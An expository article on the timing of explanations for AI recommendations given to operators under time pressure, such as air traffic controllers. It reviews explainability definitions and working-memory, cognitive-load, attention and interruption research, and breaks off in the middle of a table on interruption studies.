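# When to explain AI recommendations to operators under time pressure: during the task or afterwards

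## The moments at which a recommendation can be explained

Explainable artificial intelligence is a branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them, check them or are affected by them. Most of its research is about how to produce explanations, and much less is about when to give them. Of the papers Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) classified in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, more than sixty dealt with how to generate an explanation and four with when to present it.

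The timing of an explanation matters most to people who work under time pressure. An *operator* is a trained person who runs or supervises a safety-critical process in real time, such as an air traffic controller, a pilot, a ship's officer or a member of a control-room staff. A *recommendation* is an action that an AI system proposes and that the operator may accept, change or reject; in air traffic control it is usually called an "advisory". *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, 2026), a paper for a regulators' conference in September, lists assistance to aircrew and air traffic controllers among the uses of AI already being explored.

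In an invented case, a controller watches two aircraft, A and B, converge at the same level. An AI system proposes that A turn twenty degrees to the right. The controller must give the instruction within 60 seconds after the proposal appears on the screen, or the turn will come too late to keep the aircraft safely apart. The system can also explain that the turn takes A behind B, that a climb would bring A too close to a third aircraft, and that the calculation assumes B holds its present level and speed. It could present this explanation at any of four moments.

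| Moment | What the controller receives | Term |
|---|---|---|
| In training, weeks earlier | The general rule: the system prefers a turn behind the other aircraft to a change of level, and assumes that the other aircraft flies on as before | Advance explanation |
| Beside the recommendation, within the 60 seconds | The reasons for this turn | On-the-spot explanation |
| In the next quiet spell, perhaps ten minutes later | The same reasons, with A and B already clear of each other | Post-event explanation |
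| In a debrief after the shift | The same reasons, next to a replay of the radar picture and a record of what the controller did | Post-event explanation |

The explanation is nearly the same in every row, but the controller can use it differently. Training can cover only the general rule, because there is no aircraft A yet. If the reasons appear beside the recommendation, the controller can still refuse the turn because of them. Ten minutes later it is too late to refuse, but the controller may meet a similar conflict before the shift ends. A *debrief*, also known as an after-action review, is a structured discussion of an event after it has ended. By then somebody else is handling the traffic, and the controller can ask questions and review the replay.

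The 60 seconds are the *time budget*, the time between when a recommendation appears and the last moment at which acting on it is still safe. In that time, the controller must notice the proposal, read any reasons given, compare the proposal with the radar picture, decide, and speak the instruction to the pilot. Reasons that take 15 seconds to read use a quarter of the budget. Reasons that appear at second 50 still count as on the spot, though hardly anyone could use them.

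### Before, during or after what?

Bairy, Hagemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Formal Concepts for Explanation Timing and Justifications*, took up "When to provide an explanation?" as a question for formal modelling. Two members of that group later joined Arno Leue in proposing a definition. According to Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to a person's understanding of something, in a given context and with a given goal. The thing to be understood is the explanandum, X. If X happens at time tₓ and the explanation comes at time tₑ, there are three possibilities:

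- tₑ < tₓ: the explanation comes before X;
- tₑ = tₓ: it comes during X;
- tₑ > tₓ: it comes after X.

Leue and colleagues use a smart coffee machine as their running example. Bob orders a coffee at the terminal, fails several times and gives up. Later he learns from his phone that the machine was still cleaning itself. By then he is no longer at the machine, so Leue and colleagues treat the context of the explanation and the context of X as separate. A debrief separates them in the same way, because the conflict took place at a radar screen and the explanation comes in a meeting room.

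An explanation can be placed before, during or after X only once X is defined. In the invented case, an explanation that appears at second ten comes after the AI system's calculation, during the conflict and before the turn. The equals sign must also be read loosely, since a conflict lasts for minutes and "during" has to mean at some point within it.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a design for ships that steer themselves around other vessels while a human supervises. A supervisor needs time to take in an explanation before responding, so the software explains a manoeuvre before the ship begins it. The software simulates the movement of its own ship and the surrounding vessels in five-second steps, and runs the collision-avoidance planner again after each step. It gives the explanation when the planner first departs from the autopilot's settings in the simulation. If that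 doesn't happen, the simulation stops at a time limit, beyond which the predicted positions are less reliable. The explanation therefore comes before the manoeuvre but during the supervisor's work. This gives the supervisor more time to respond, but the explanation is based on a prediction that may turn out wrong.

The boundary that matters to an operator is the last safe moment to act. An explanation is on the spot if it is available while the operator can still act on the recommendation, and post-event if it comes after the event is over. There is a short period between the two, when the controller has given the instruction and A is turning but has not yet cleared B. An explanation given then is too late for the decision, and the controller still has to watch the manoeuvre.

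The operator's role also affects how much time there is. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, distinguishes a person who makes a decision using an AI output (a human "in the loop") from one who watches a system act and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). The controller in the invented case is in the loop, and the ship's supervisor is on the loop. CERRE expects explanations for people in the loop to help them choose a course of action in a relatively short time. For people on the loop, it recommends only the critical information they need to see that the system is working correctly. People who challenge or audit a decision afterwards are under less time pressure and can study the details.

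Explanations of single recommendations differ from *transparency*, which here means a display of what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen, usually kept on screen throughout the task. Machine-learning researchers use the word differently. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), transparency concerns how the model works and is the opposite of being a black box. A system can be transparent in either sense without being transparent in the other. For example, a neural network that nobody can understand may feed a display that keeps the operator well informed.

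### "Post-hoc" and "post-event"

The term "post hoc", Latin for "after this", causes worse confusion. In machine learning, "this" is usually the training of the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction. A method is intrinsic if the explanation is part of the model's own computation, and post hoc if a separate procedure explains a model that is already trained. One such procedure is SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. This definition doesn't specify when a person sees the explanation. Most of the methods the paper reviews are post hoc, and they typically produce a heatmap that is available to the pathologist along with the model's prediction.

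Other authors use "post-hoc" to mean after the event. Leue and colleagues apply it to any explanation with tₑ > tₓ. *XABPs* (2025), a paper on automated business processes, likewise reserves the term for explanations produced after a process has finished, for auditing, debugging or understanding the outcome. Rosenfeld and Richardson avoid the clash by listing "post-hoc" among the ways to generate an explanation and, in a separate list, "after the task" among the times to present it.

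In the invented case, an explanation can be post-hoc in the machine-learning sense and still reach the controller on the spot. Suppose the AI system is a neural network that finished its training last year. At second five, a separate procedure works out which inputs weighed most in the proposed turn, and at second six the result is on the screen. An explanation can also be both intrinsic and post-event, if the system follows written rules and the controller does not see the rule behind the turn until the evening debrief. A finding that "post-hoc explanations" help or hinder people is therefore evidence about timing only if one knows when the participants saw them. The term "post-event" avoids this ambiguity.

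### What the explanation is for

Lists of reasons for explaining AI systems differ according to whom the author has in mind. Rosenfeld and Richardson give six reasons, including scientific discovery, and CERRE derives five from European law, including the citizen's ability to contest a decision. Four purposes cover most of the reasons relevant to operators and their organisations.

The first moment is while the operator is still deciding. For example, an air traffic controller reads that a climb would bring aircraft A too close to a third aircraft, and stops considering a climb.

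Catching an error is a special case of deciding, and the one with the most at stake. Suppose the controller cleared B to climb half a minute ago and the AI system has not yet received that clearance. The proposed turn may look sensible on the screen, but the controller can spot the mistake from the line in the explanation that has B holding its present level. A controller who accepts the turn anyway shows *over-reliance*, which means accepting a wrong recommendation that the operator could have rejected.

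Learning how the system generally behaves takes longer. After a few dozen conflicts, a controller may know that it tends to propose turns rather than climbs and always assumes steady flight, and this knowledge may help them check later proposals faster.

An account of what was done also serves people other than operators, such as supervisors, engineers and accident investigators. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA distinguishes developers and investigators, who want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings, from crews and controllers, who want explanations suited to the operation.

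Of these purposes, only deciding and catching errors require the explanation immediately. If it reaches the controller one minute after the turn, it is useless for the decision. If it reveals an error, A is already on the wrong heading, and the controller has a new and probably more urgent problem to solve. The delay matters little for learning, provided the explanation comes before the next conflict of the same kind, and it doesn't affect accounting as long as the data survive. Accounting requires only a recorder during the 60 seconds, and EASA accordingly wants manufacturers to provide the means to record whatever is needed to explain the system's behaviour "post operations".

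One objection to this division is that it leaves out trust. EASA names building trust first among the end user's needs during operation, and Rosenfeld and Richardson suggest that explanations meant to build it might come during the task, especially when the system has erred. But trust in the system as a whole grows or shrinks over many shifts, and reasons read in a quiet spell or a debrief can help build it. Trust in a particular recommended turn is hard to distinguish from the decision to accept it, so it already falls under the first purpose.

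This division also shows only when an explanation must arrive to help with a decision, not whether the operator needs one. A controller may be able to check the turn faster by looking at the radar picture than by reading reasons for it. Training can also provide part of the explanation in advance. Someone who learned in training that the system assumes steady flight can think of B's new clearance without reading an explanation. But training cannot provide the facts of the particular case, such as the third aircraft above.

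An experiment with AI alerts suggests that a message can help people act in time without improving their overall understanding of the situation. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) compared two policies for alerting people to problems in a time-critical task, which differed in the choice of alerts, their timing and how specific they were. Participants detected 7.3 percentage points more of the problems with the better policy. When their awareness was low, they detected 86.0% with the better policy and 74.5% with the other. But the better policy showed no overall advantage when the researchers asked participants after each scene what they believed about the situation. One participant reported that the load "was high enough that I was not committing things to memory". This evidence is limited because the later questions tested memory as well as understanding, and because an alert conveys less than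 an explanation.

### Why the timing is a safety question

A designer has to decide which explanations an operator should get within the time budget and which should wait. There are two reasons to doubt that showing everything at once, including unnecessary explanations, is harmless.

An explanation that nobody reads provides no protection. By Leue and colleagues' definition, it is not even an explanation, since it contributes to no one's understanding. Suppose the controller accepts the turn at second 20 without looking at the reasons. Displaying the faulty assumption about B then made no difference, although it was on the screen the whole time. The organisation may still count the display as a safeguard and relax some other check because of it. Simply putting a text in front of the operator is not enough, just as EASA warns regulators that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

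An explanation that the operator does read can also do harm if it comes at the wrong moment. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025), which covers emergency work, argues that an explanation will distract or delay users unless its timing fits both the phase of the task and the attention they have to spare. Rosenfeld and Richardson give a commercial example in which more detail may make an online share trader more confident, but the price moves while the trader reads it. Similarly, while a controller reads about aircraft A and B, other aircraft in the sector keep climbing, descending and calling in. Aviation guidance calls for "appropriate timing", but what is appropriate depends first on how much a busy person can hold in working memory, which is small and has to hold both the traffic and the explanation.

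## How working memory limits what an operator can take in

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information during a task. The controller deciding about aircraft A and B may also be holding B's latest clearance, the position of a third aircraft and the call sign of a pilot waiting for an answer. An explanation gives the controller more to hold, and reading it takes attention away from the information already held. Psychologists have measured both effects, mostly by asking students to remember letters or words while doing something else.

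### The parts of working memory

In the 1970s the British psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch had students repeat strings of up to eight digits while they solved reasoning problems. Eight digits is close to the most that people can repeat, so if a single store did both jobs, the reasoning should have collapsed. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, recalls that it didn't. With eight digits the students took about 50% longer, and their error rate stayed at around 5%. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that working memory has several parts. The current version of the model has four:

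- The *phonological loop* holds words and numbers as sounds, which fade unless the person repeats them aloud or silently. A controller would use it for a level that a pilot has just read back.
- The *visuospatial sketchpad* holds shapes, colours and positions, such as the point where the tracks of A and B will cross.
- The *central executive* directs attention, for example from the conflict to an incoming call.
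- The *episodic buffer*, a later addition, combines material from the other parts and from long-term memory.

Much of the research on the phonological loop bears on how to word an explanation. People who heard or read five one-syllable words recalled about 90% of them, but only about 50% when the words had five syllables. Words that sound alike are even harder to recall. In one of Baddeley's early experiments, participants got around 80% right with dissimilar words and 10% with lists such as "mat, can, man". An explanation that names three long, similar-sounding call signs should therefore be hard to hold in mind.

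Spoken words enter the phonological loop directly, but written words enter it only if the reader silently pronounces them. Repeatedly saying "the" is enough to prevent this. A controller who reads an explanation while talking to a pilot has the same problem. The controller may still understand the sentence, since a stroke patient with a badly damaged loop understood short sentences normally. But the controller is more likely to forget exact numbers and call signs.

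### How many things fit

Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that people can hold three to five *chunks* in short-term memory, about four on average. He also argues that the best-known figure, seven items, from a 1956 article by George Miller, was largely a rhetorical device. A chunk is a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with whatever else the person is holding in memory. For example, the letters FBICBSIBMIRS are four chunks to someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS, but twelve to someone who sees no pattern.

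Cowan's figure applies when people can neither group nor rehearse the items. They often recall more when they can do either, and researchers still disagree about what exactly is limited. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when Chen and Cowan blocked silent rehearsal, participants recalled about three chunks regardless of list length or chunk size.

Cowan deliberately leaves out tasks in which the items stay visible, because people can then look again instead of remembering. A controller can also reread reasons that stay on the screen, so the limit does not support a design rule such as "no more than four reasons per recommendation". It applies to what the controller must remember while looking elsewhere, and to facts that no display shows. A controller who is already remembering four such things cannot also remember even one reason from the AI system, unless it connects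 with something already in mind.

### Load as a share of time

A count of chunks leaves out time, which is what an operator is short of. Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos made time central in their *time-based resource-sharing model*. Camos and Barrouillet (2014), in *Attentional and non-attentional systems in the maintenance of verbal information*, set out how it works:

1. Holding information and processing information both need attention.
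2. Attention can serve only one of them at a time.
3. Whatever a person is holding begins to fade as soon as attention leaves it.
4. People therefore switch back and forth rapidly, refreshing what they hold before it disappears.

Silent repetition is a partial exception, because it takes very little attention. In one experiment, students judged whether numbers were odd or even while remembering up to seven letters. Remembering up to four letters did not slow them down. Each letter beyond four added roughly 50 milliseconds to a response, which Camos and Barrouillet interpret as the time needed to refresh one item.

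In this model, cognitive load is the share of the available time during which a task captures attention. Barrouillet and Camos (2014), in *On the proper reading of the TBRS model*, write it as

CL = aN/T

The formula describes a laboratory task in which people memorise letters shown one at a time and, after each letter, classify a series of digits as odd or even. *a* is how long each digit holds their attention, *N* is the number of digits after each letter, and *T* is the time available to process them. If four digits take half a second each and the next letter comes after six seconds, CL is 0.5 × 4 / 6, or about 0.33. Across many such experiments, the number of letters or words that people could recall fell linearly as CL rose. The type of task between the items made little difference once the time it took up was accounted for.

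The same calculation works for the explanation of A's turn. If the explanation has eight short phrases and each captures the controller's attention for one second, *a* is 1 and *N* is 8.

| What the controller does | Seconds of captured attention | Seconds available (T) | CL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads eight phrases in 10 seconds | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Reads eight phrases over 60 seconds, with nothing else to do | 8 | 60 | 0.13 |
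| Reads eight phrases over 60 seconds, with 40 seconds of other work | 48 | 60 | 0.80 |
| Reads four phrases in 5 seconds | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Reads four phrases in 10 seconds | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |

A controller who has ten seconds to read the whole text gets a quarter of a second after each phrase to go back to the traffic. Having sixty seconds would increase that to six and a half seconds. But controllers seldom have a minute free of other work, and if radio calls and other aircraft take up 40 seconds of it, the load is as high as it was with ten seconds.

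The rows with four phrases separate the effect of an explanation's length from that of its pace. Halving both the text and the time allowed for it leaves the load unchanged, as the formula implies. Barrouillet and Camos also report several experiments in which adding digits at a constant pace did not affect recall. Shortening an explanation therefore protects the controller's memory for traffic only if the controller spends the saved seconds on the traffic. Either way, a shorter explanation uses less of the time budget.

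These figures probably understate how much an explanation burdens an operator. Participants in the laboratory can forget each digit once they have classified it, but a controller has to remember at least some of the explanation, so it adds to memory load as well as being a distraction. *How does Working Memory Promote Traces in Episodic Memory?* describes experiments in which a higher load also reduced what people recalled later, which matters for learning from an explanation as well as for using it.

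People remember less and process less when they have to do both at once. In *Quantifying resource sharing in working memory*, Pougeon, Camos and colleagues (2024) measured the most letters each of 24 students could remember and the most digits each could classify, then had them do both tasks together at those limits. The students recalled 4.17 letters in the right position, down from 5.62 when they only had to remember letters. The number of digits they classified correctly in six seconds fell from 4.87 to 3.39.

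In a repeat of the experiment, 48 other students had to keep saying "ba bi bou" throughout. The number of letters recalled fell from 3.33 to 1.73. This is a reason for caution about reading during a radio call, although controllers don't talk continuously. Students still combined memory and processing better than they could have if both drew entirely on one shared resource. In that case, the two scores, each as a percentage of the student's best, should have added up to 100 at most. They added up to 124 without the constant talking and 107 with it.

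### Does time itself cause the forgetting?

Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky think memories do not fade with time. They repeated one of the experiments used to argue that memories do fade, in which people remember letters while processing digits, and varied the number of digits. They got the same result but drew the opposite conclusion. If memories faded during each digit by more than the following pause restored, a longer run of digits should cause more forgetting, and it didn't. Barrouillet and Camos reply that everything in memory fades together, while people refresh one item at a time. If a pause is long enough to refresh four letters, people will remember four through any number of digits and lose a fifth early on, so adding digits need not cause more forgetting.

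The main alternative to decay as an explanation for forgetting is *interference*, in which new material disrupts or displaces what is already in memory. Cowan calls the dispute nearly intractable because new material usually arrives as time passes, so either decay or interference could explain the loss. The link between load and recall doesn't depend on settling this dispute. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* includes both causes, and its simulations still produce lower recall at higher loads.

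The two accounts lead to different advice for designing explanations, though. If memories decay, the controller needs pauses between phrases. If memories interfere with each other, pauses help less, and it matters more that the explanation does not resemble the traffic data. An explanation full of levels, headings and call signs would be the worst case, because the controller is already holding others in memory.

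### Text, speech and marks on the radar display

*Cognitive load theory*, which the Australian psychologist John Sweller developed from the 1980s onwards, comes from research on teaching. Load in this theory is not a share of time. It depends mainly on how many elements a learner must relate to one another at once. The theory distinguishes three types:

- *Intrinsic load* comes from the matter itself, given what the person already knows. The controller has to relate A, B and the third aircraft to each other however well the system presents them.
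- *Extraneous load* comes from the presentation. If the text gives only the third aircraft's call sign, the controller must search the radar display for it.
- *Germane load* is the effort that goes into learning something general, for instance that the system prefers turns to changes of level. Later versions of the theory treat it as the part of working memory that deals with intrinsic load, and no longer as a separate load.

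Germane load can wait for a debrief, since learning is not urgent, but extraneous load is of no use at any time.

Two effects from this research concern the form of an explanation. The *split-attention effect* is that people learn less when two sources that make sense only together are separated in place or time. Text in a side panel has this drawback because the controller must match each phrase to a symbol on the radar. A debrief that explains the turn without showing the traffic has it too. The *transient-information effect* is that people do worse with information that disappears before they have finished with it, such as a long spoken sentence. They have to remember the beginning while listening to the end, and can't go back as a reader can.

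Cognitive load theory therefore favours marks on the radar display, such as a line for B's assumed path and a ring around the third aircraft, because they sit next to what they refer to and stay there as long as needed. But the line doesn't show why the system assumed that path, and marks for every possible reason would hide the traffic.

The American engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed in his *multiple resource theory* that two tasks done at once interfere to the extent that they need the same resources. The theory separates seeing from hearing, words from spatial information, and perceiving or thinking from responding. With it, one can ask which channel is free when a controller is watching traffic and talking on the radio.

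| Form of explanation | What it needs | What it competes with | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text beside the recommendation | Eyes, words | Watching the traffic; composing and understanding radio messages | As long as it stays on the screen |
| Speech | Ears, words | Hearing the pilots; composing instructions | Gone once spoken |
| Marks on the radar display | Eyes, spatial judgement | Judging the tracks of other aircraft | As long as they stay on the screen |
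| Vibration | Touch | Very little | Gone once felt |

Touch is the only channel that is fully free, but while a vibration can signal that something needs attention, it can hardly convey why. During a radio call, marks are the best way to give a reason because they need few words. Speech becomes more practical between calls, if it is short and no pilot starts talking over it.

Speaking an explanation instead of displaying it may help less than one would expect. While driving on a Californian freeway and listening to a football game, Baddeley formed a clear picture of the field and noticed his car weaving from lane to lane. In later laboratory work, following a moving light disrupted memory for visual and spatial material but not memory for words. A spoken sentence about A passing behind B also describes a scene, and the controller may have to picture it with the same part of working memory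 that is keeping track of the radar.

Cowan and Wickens disagree about how much changing the channel can help. Cowan argues for one central limit of about four chunks, and lists Wickens's idea of several specialised limits among the opposing views. If Cowan is right, speaking the reasons frees the controller's eyes but still takes up the same central store, whereas Wickens's view implies that a well-chosen channel lets the controller use some capacity that would otherwise go unused. The results of Pougeon and colleagues fall somewhere between these positions, since remembering and processing clearly interfered with each other but did not compete for every resource.

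### What expertise changes

Most people in these experiments were remembering material that meant nothing to them, whereas controllers know their material very well. An experienced controller may see A, B and their tracks as one familiar kind of conflict and hold it in mind as a single chunk, while a trainee has to hold two positions, two headings and a shared level. The same explanation then takes up less of the experienced controller's working memory.

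K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in the 1990s that experts learn, through long practice, to store details of the current task quickly in long-term memory, together with cues for retrieving them, so they need to hold only the cues in working memory. Ericsson and Kintsch called this *long-term working memory*, and it could explain why skilled people often resume a task after an interruption without losing track of it. If the theory is right, an experienced controller should be able to look away to read an explanation and still recover the traffic picture. But the skill covers only what a person has practised, so it would do little to help the controller remember the reasons that a new AI system presents in an unfamiliar format.

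Gary Klein's *recognition-primed decision* model casts doubt on the usual practice of explaining a recommendation by comparing options. Klein studied commanders of fire crews and found that they seldom made such comparisons. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, thought of an action that usually works, imagined carrying it out and went ahead unless they saw a problem. Controllers who decide this way would have less use for an explanation of why a turn is better than a climb than for a sign that the situation is not the type it appears to be. In the invented case, that sign is the line that lists B as holding its level when B has just received a clearance to climb.

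Time pressure probably makes people rely on recognition even more. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) concludes from the literature and two expert workshops that time pressure narrows attention to the most conspicuous cues and leads people to use rules of thumb. It adds that these rules often serve experts well. The paper recommends that information be "dosed" according to the situation and the attention a person has to spare, but it reports no experiment testing this advice.

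Cognitive load theorists have also described an *expertise reversal effect*, in which guidance that helps novices can hinder experts. Guidance gives novices the knowledge they need to organise the material. Experts already have that knowledge but still have to use working memory to read the guidance and check that it agrees with what they know. This suggests giving trainees full reasons and experienced controllers only the exceptions. But a controller with twenty years of experience, who knows far more about traffic than the explanation contains, may still be a novice with the system and know nothing about how it predicts B's path. Explaining this in advance could fill that gap.

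### What stress does to working memory

An operator with seconds to act is often under stress. The largest body of evidence on how stress affects working memory comes from laboratory experiments in which people take a memory test after a stressful task, such as giving a speech to a stern panel or holding a hand in ice water. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, combined 34 such studies with 1,353 participants. On average, stress impaired working memory (Hedges' *g* = −0.197, 95% confidence interval −0.330 to −0.064). Hedges' *g* is the difference between the stressed and unstressed groups in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58 in 100 unstressed people would do better than the average stressed person.

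This effect is small overall, but it varied with memory load. It was −0.303 in tests with a high load and −0.049 in the others, which Shields and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. An explanation that fills the controller's remaining working memory might therefore do more harm in an emergency than during routine work. The meta-analysis cannot confirm this, because it excluded experiments in which people did two tasks at once.

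One review, *The Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Memory and Cognitive Ability* (2020), covered 51 studies and found no overall effect of stress on working memory. It looked only at stress from social situations, whereas Shields and colleagues also included pain and physical hardship. The kind of memory test may also explain part of the disagreement. In *Isolating Working Memory Gating Processes Under Stress*, Calderan, Gambarota and colleagues (2025) combined 42 studies with 2,008 participants and found lower accuracy under stress only in tasks where people had to both keep and update information. Traffic control is such a task, because each clearance and radar sweep changes what the controller has to remember.

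In the one experiment with licensed pilots, *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2024), 21 young men went through a filmed interview and mental arithmetic in front of two unfriendly examiners, while 21 others read and did easy sums. All of them then took an *n*-back test, in which they compared each digit with the one *n* places earlier. The stressed pilots were slightly more accurate than the others at 1-back (95% against 92%), and the groups did not differ reliably at 2-back. However, the meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues found most of the impairment from stress at high load, which it defined as 3-back or above, and the experiment did not test the pilots at that level.

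The time since the stressful event also matters. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025), in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*, identify the worst periods for working memory as the first ten minutes after acute stress and again after more than 25 minutes. A 60-second time budget can fall entirely within those first ten minutes. A debrief that starts half an hour after a near miss may fall into the later period, so postponing an explanation does not guarantee that the operator will be able to take it in.

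### Predictions to test on operators

This research leads to predictions about when to explain recommendations, but the experiments behind it did not test those predictions on operators. The pilots in Liang and colleagues' experiment compared digits and received no explanations. The students in the time-based experiments did not have to keep aircraft apart or judge whether a recommendation was right. Forgetting a letter in an experiment also differs from making a bad decision at work, since a controller who has lost track of an aircraft's level can usually look it up in a second or two.

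A simulator study could test Barrouillet and Camos's model fairly directly. The experimenters would give controllers either ten or sixty seconds to read the same explanation, keep the other traffic equally busy, and then blank the radar and ask for the levels of the other aircraft. If recall depends on the share of time the explanation occupies attention, it should be worse in the ten-second group. A second version could keep the pace constant and replace the levels and call signs in the text with plain descriptions. Better recall after this change would suggest interference. Running both versions with trainees and experienced controllers would show whether the expertise reversal effect holds when people are working rather than studying.

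Such a study would also have to choose when the explanation appears. The students in Pougeon and colleagues' study knew that digits would follow every letter, so they could prepare. But an AI system presents its reasons when it has a recommendation, and the controller may be halfway through giving someone else an instruction.

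## What reading an explanation costs in the middle of a task

If the controller is telling another pilot to descend when the proposed turn for aircraft A appears with its reasons beside it, the explanation is an interruption, even though it concerns the controller's own work. The controller has to notice it, finish the descent instruction or put it aside, read the reasons, judge whether they fit the traffic, and return to any unfinished task. Every step takes time, and the controller may forget a task that was put aside. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) notes that US accident investigators attributed plane crashes partly to interruptions of pilots' pre-take-off checklists.

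### Noticing the explanation

Christopher Wickens, who proposed the multiple resource theory, also developed a model of what people pay attention to. He and his colleagues first used it to predict where pilots look in a cockpit, and other researchers later applied it to drivers. Its name, SEEV, stands for four factors:

- *Salience* is how strongly new information stands out. Flashing text has more of it than steady text.
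- *Effort* is the physical effort of looking, for instance turning to a panel at the side.
- *Expectancy* is how often new information appears there.
- *Value* is what the person expects to gain from it.

Bairy and Fränzle (2024), in *Efficiently Explained*, write the probability that a person attends to an item as

P(A) = S − Ef + Ex · V

None of the factors has a natural unit, so whoever uses the formula must choose the scores. Because expectancy multiplies value, a panel that changes constantly but never matters gets little attention. If the AI system is nearly always right, its reasons seldom change the controller's decision, so they have less value and the controller will probably look at them less. A flashing border could compensate, but it would also draw the controller's eyes away when other traffic needs attention.

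Bairy and Fränzle use SEEV to decide when a self-driving car should explain itself. In their example, the car stops at a green light to let an emergency vehicle pass. An explanation takes the passenger some mental effort, but without one the passenger may start searching the street for the reason, which takes more. The passenger becomes more likely to search as time passes. Their program works backwards from the stop, second by second, to find when an explanation would keep the expected effort lowest. For events between 5 and 15 seconds away, the best time is 3 seconds before the event. For events 16 or more seconds away, the program gives two explanations, one near the start and one 3 seconds before the event.

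In *Optimal Explanation Generation Using Attention Distribution Model*, Bairy and Fränzle (2023) had earlier studied a car that detects a hazard and only later identifies it as a deer or a cyclist. In that study, giving two explanations was the better choice from 10 seconds on. The results of both versions depend on invented costs, such as 0.4 for a second of searching and 0.3 for giving an explanation, which Bairy and Fränzle call "just educated guesses".

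In a later experiment, reported in *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues had 17 participants (mean age 44.7) play a game based on this work. Participants responded to colour words and then collected coins of the colour named by a brief cue, amid distractions. They took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the cue, which Bairy and colleagues describe as a close match to the 3 seconds from the model.

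But the 3 seconds are the lead time at which the model predicts the least effort, while the 2.58 seconds are a reaction time. The abstract of *Timing Matters* reports the reaction time and workload ratings but does not compare cues given at different moments, so the result cannot show that explaining 3 seconds ahead is better than explaining one or ten seconds ahead. It does suggest a minimum lead time, because the average player could not have acted on a cue that came two seconds before the deadline. The minimum for a controller must be longer, since judging a reason takes longer than recognising a colour.

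### Putting the current task aside

While the controller reads, the unfinished descent instruction survives only as an intention. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that people have no special store for intentions, and that they remember and forget them like anything else. At any moment, the most active goal in memory determines what a person does. They calculate a goal's activation, *m*, as

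m = ln(n/√T)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind since forming it, and *T* is the time since then. Altmann and Trafton assume that a person can bring a goal to mind once every 100 milliseconds. A controller who concentrates on the descent instruction for two seconds therefore does so 20 times. If the controller then reads without thinking of it again, its activation falls as follows:

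| Seconds spent reading | T in seconds | Activation m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.02 |
| 15 | 17 | 1.58 |
| 30 | 32 | 1.26 |
| 60 | 62 | 0.93 |

Activation falls nearly twice as much in the first five seconds of reading as in the last thirty. Rehearsal slows the decline. If the controller thinks of the descent ten times during 15 seconds of reading, *n* rises to 30 and activation is 1.98 instead of 1.58.

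An activation of 1.58 is enough only if it exceeds the *interference level*, which Altmann and Trafton define as the expected activation of the strongest competing goal. If the controller has just spent two seconds concentrating on A's turn, that goal has an activation of 2.65. The controller then needs a cue to retrieve the older goal, such as the symbol of the aircraft that is waiting to descend. The cue works only if the controller had it in mind together with the goal before the interruption and comes across it again afterwards.

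Altmann and Trafton tested the model against times and errors from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and often have to postpone one move until they have made others. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people during a similar puzzle and found, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (2006), that people took longer to recover their goal after longer and more complex interruptions. In separate experiments, Hodgetts and Jones found that people resumed faster if they had a moment to prepare before the interruption, and more slowly if the visual cues changed during it.

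Both findings matter for the controller. When a proposal appears in the middle of a transmission, the controller has no time to prepare unless they ignore it until the sentence is finished. The cues on a radar display also change constantly, since an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers two nautical miles in 15 seconds.

### Returning to it

Monk and colleagues measured how long people take to resume a task after an interruption. Twelve students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons for the start time, end time, day and channel. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared, and the students had to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. The *resumption lag*, the time from when the recorder reappeared to the next click, averaged 1.55 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when nothing interrupted the students. Each interruption therefore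 delayed them by about 0.6 seconds beyond its own length.

In a second experiment with 12 other students, the interruptions lasted up to 58 seconds. The resumption lag in milliseconds closely followed the curve

lag = 1,032 + 189.4 ln(x)

where *x* is the length of the interruption in seconds. This gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.54 after 15 seconds and 1.80 after 58 seconds. The curve began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. Cutting an explanation from 15 seconds to 3 would therefore save 12 seconds of reading but only about 0.3 seconds on the return.

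The risk of errors is a better reason to keep the interruption short. In the second experiment, students resumed with the wrong step 2% of the time after 3 seconds, 5% after 13 seconds and 10% after 38 or 58 seconds. Only the difference between the shortest and the two longest interruptions was statistically reliable. In the first experiment, where interruptions lasted at most 13 seconds, their length had no statistically reliable effect on errors.

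The effect of an interruption also depends on what people do during it. In a third experiment, 36 students spent the interruption looking at a blank screen, tracking the aeroplane, or listening to letters and comparing each with the one before.

| Activity during the interruption | Average resumption lag | Wrong step on return |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.32 s | 2% |
| Tracking the aeroplane | 1.61 s | 1% |
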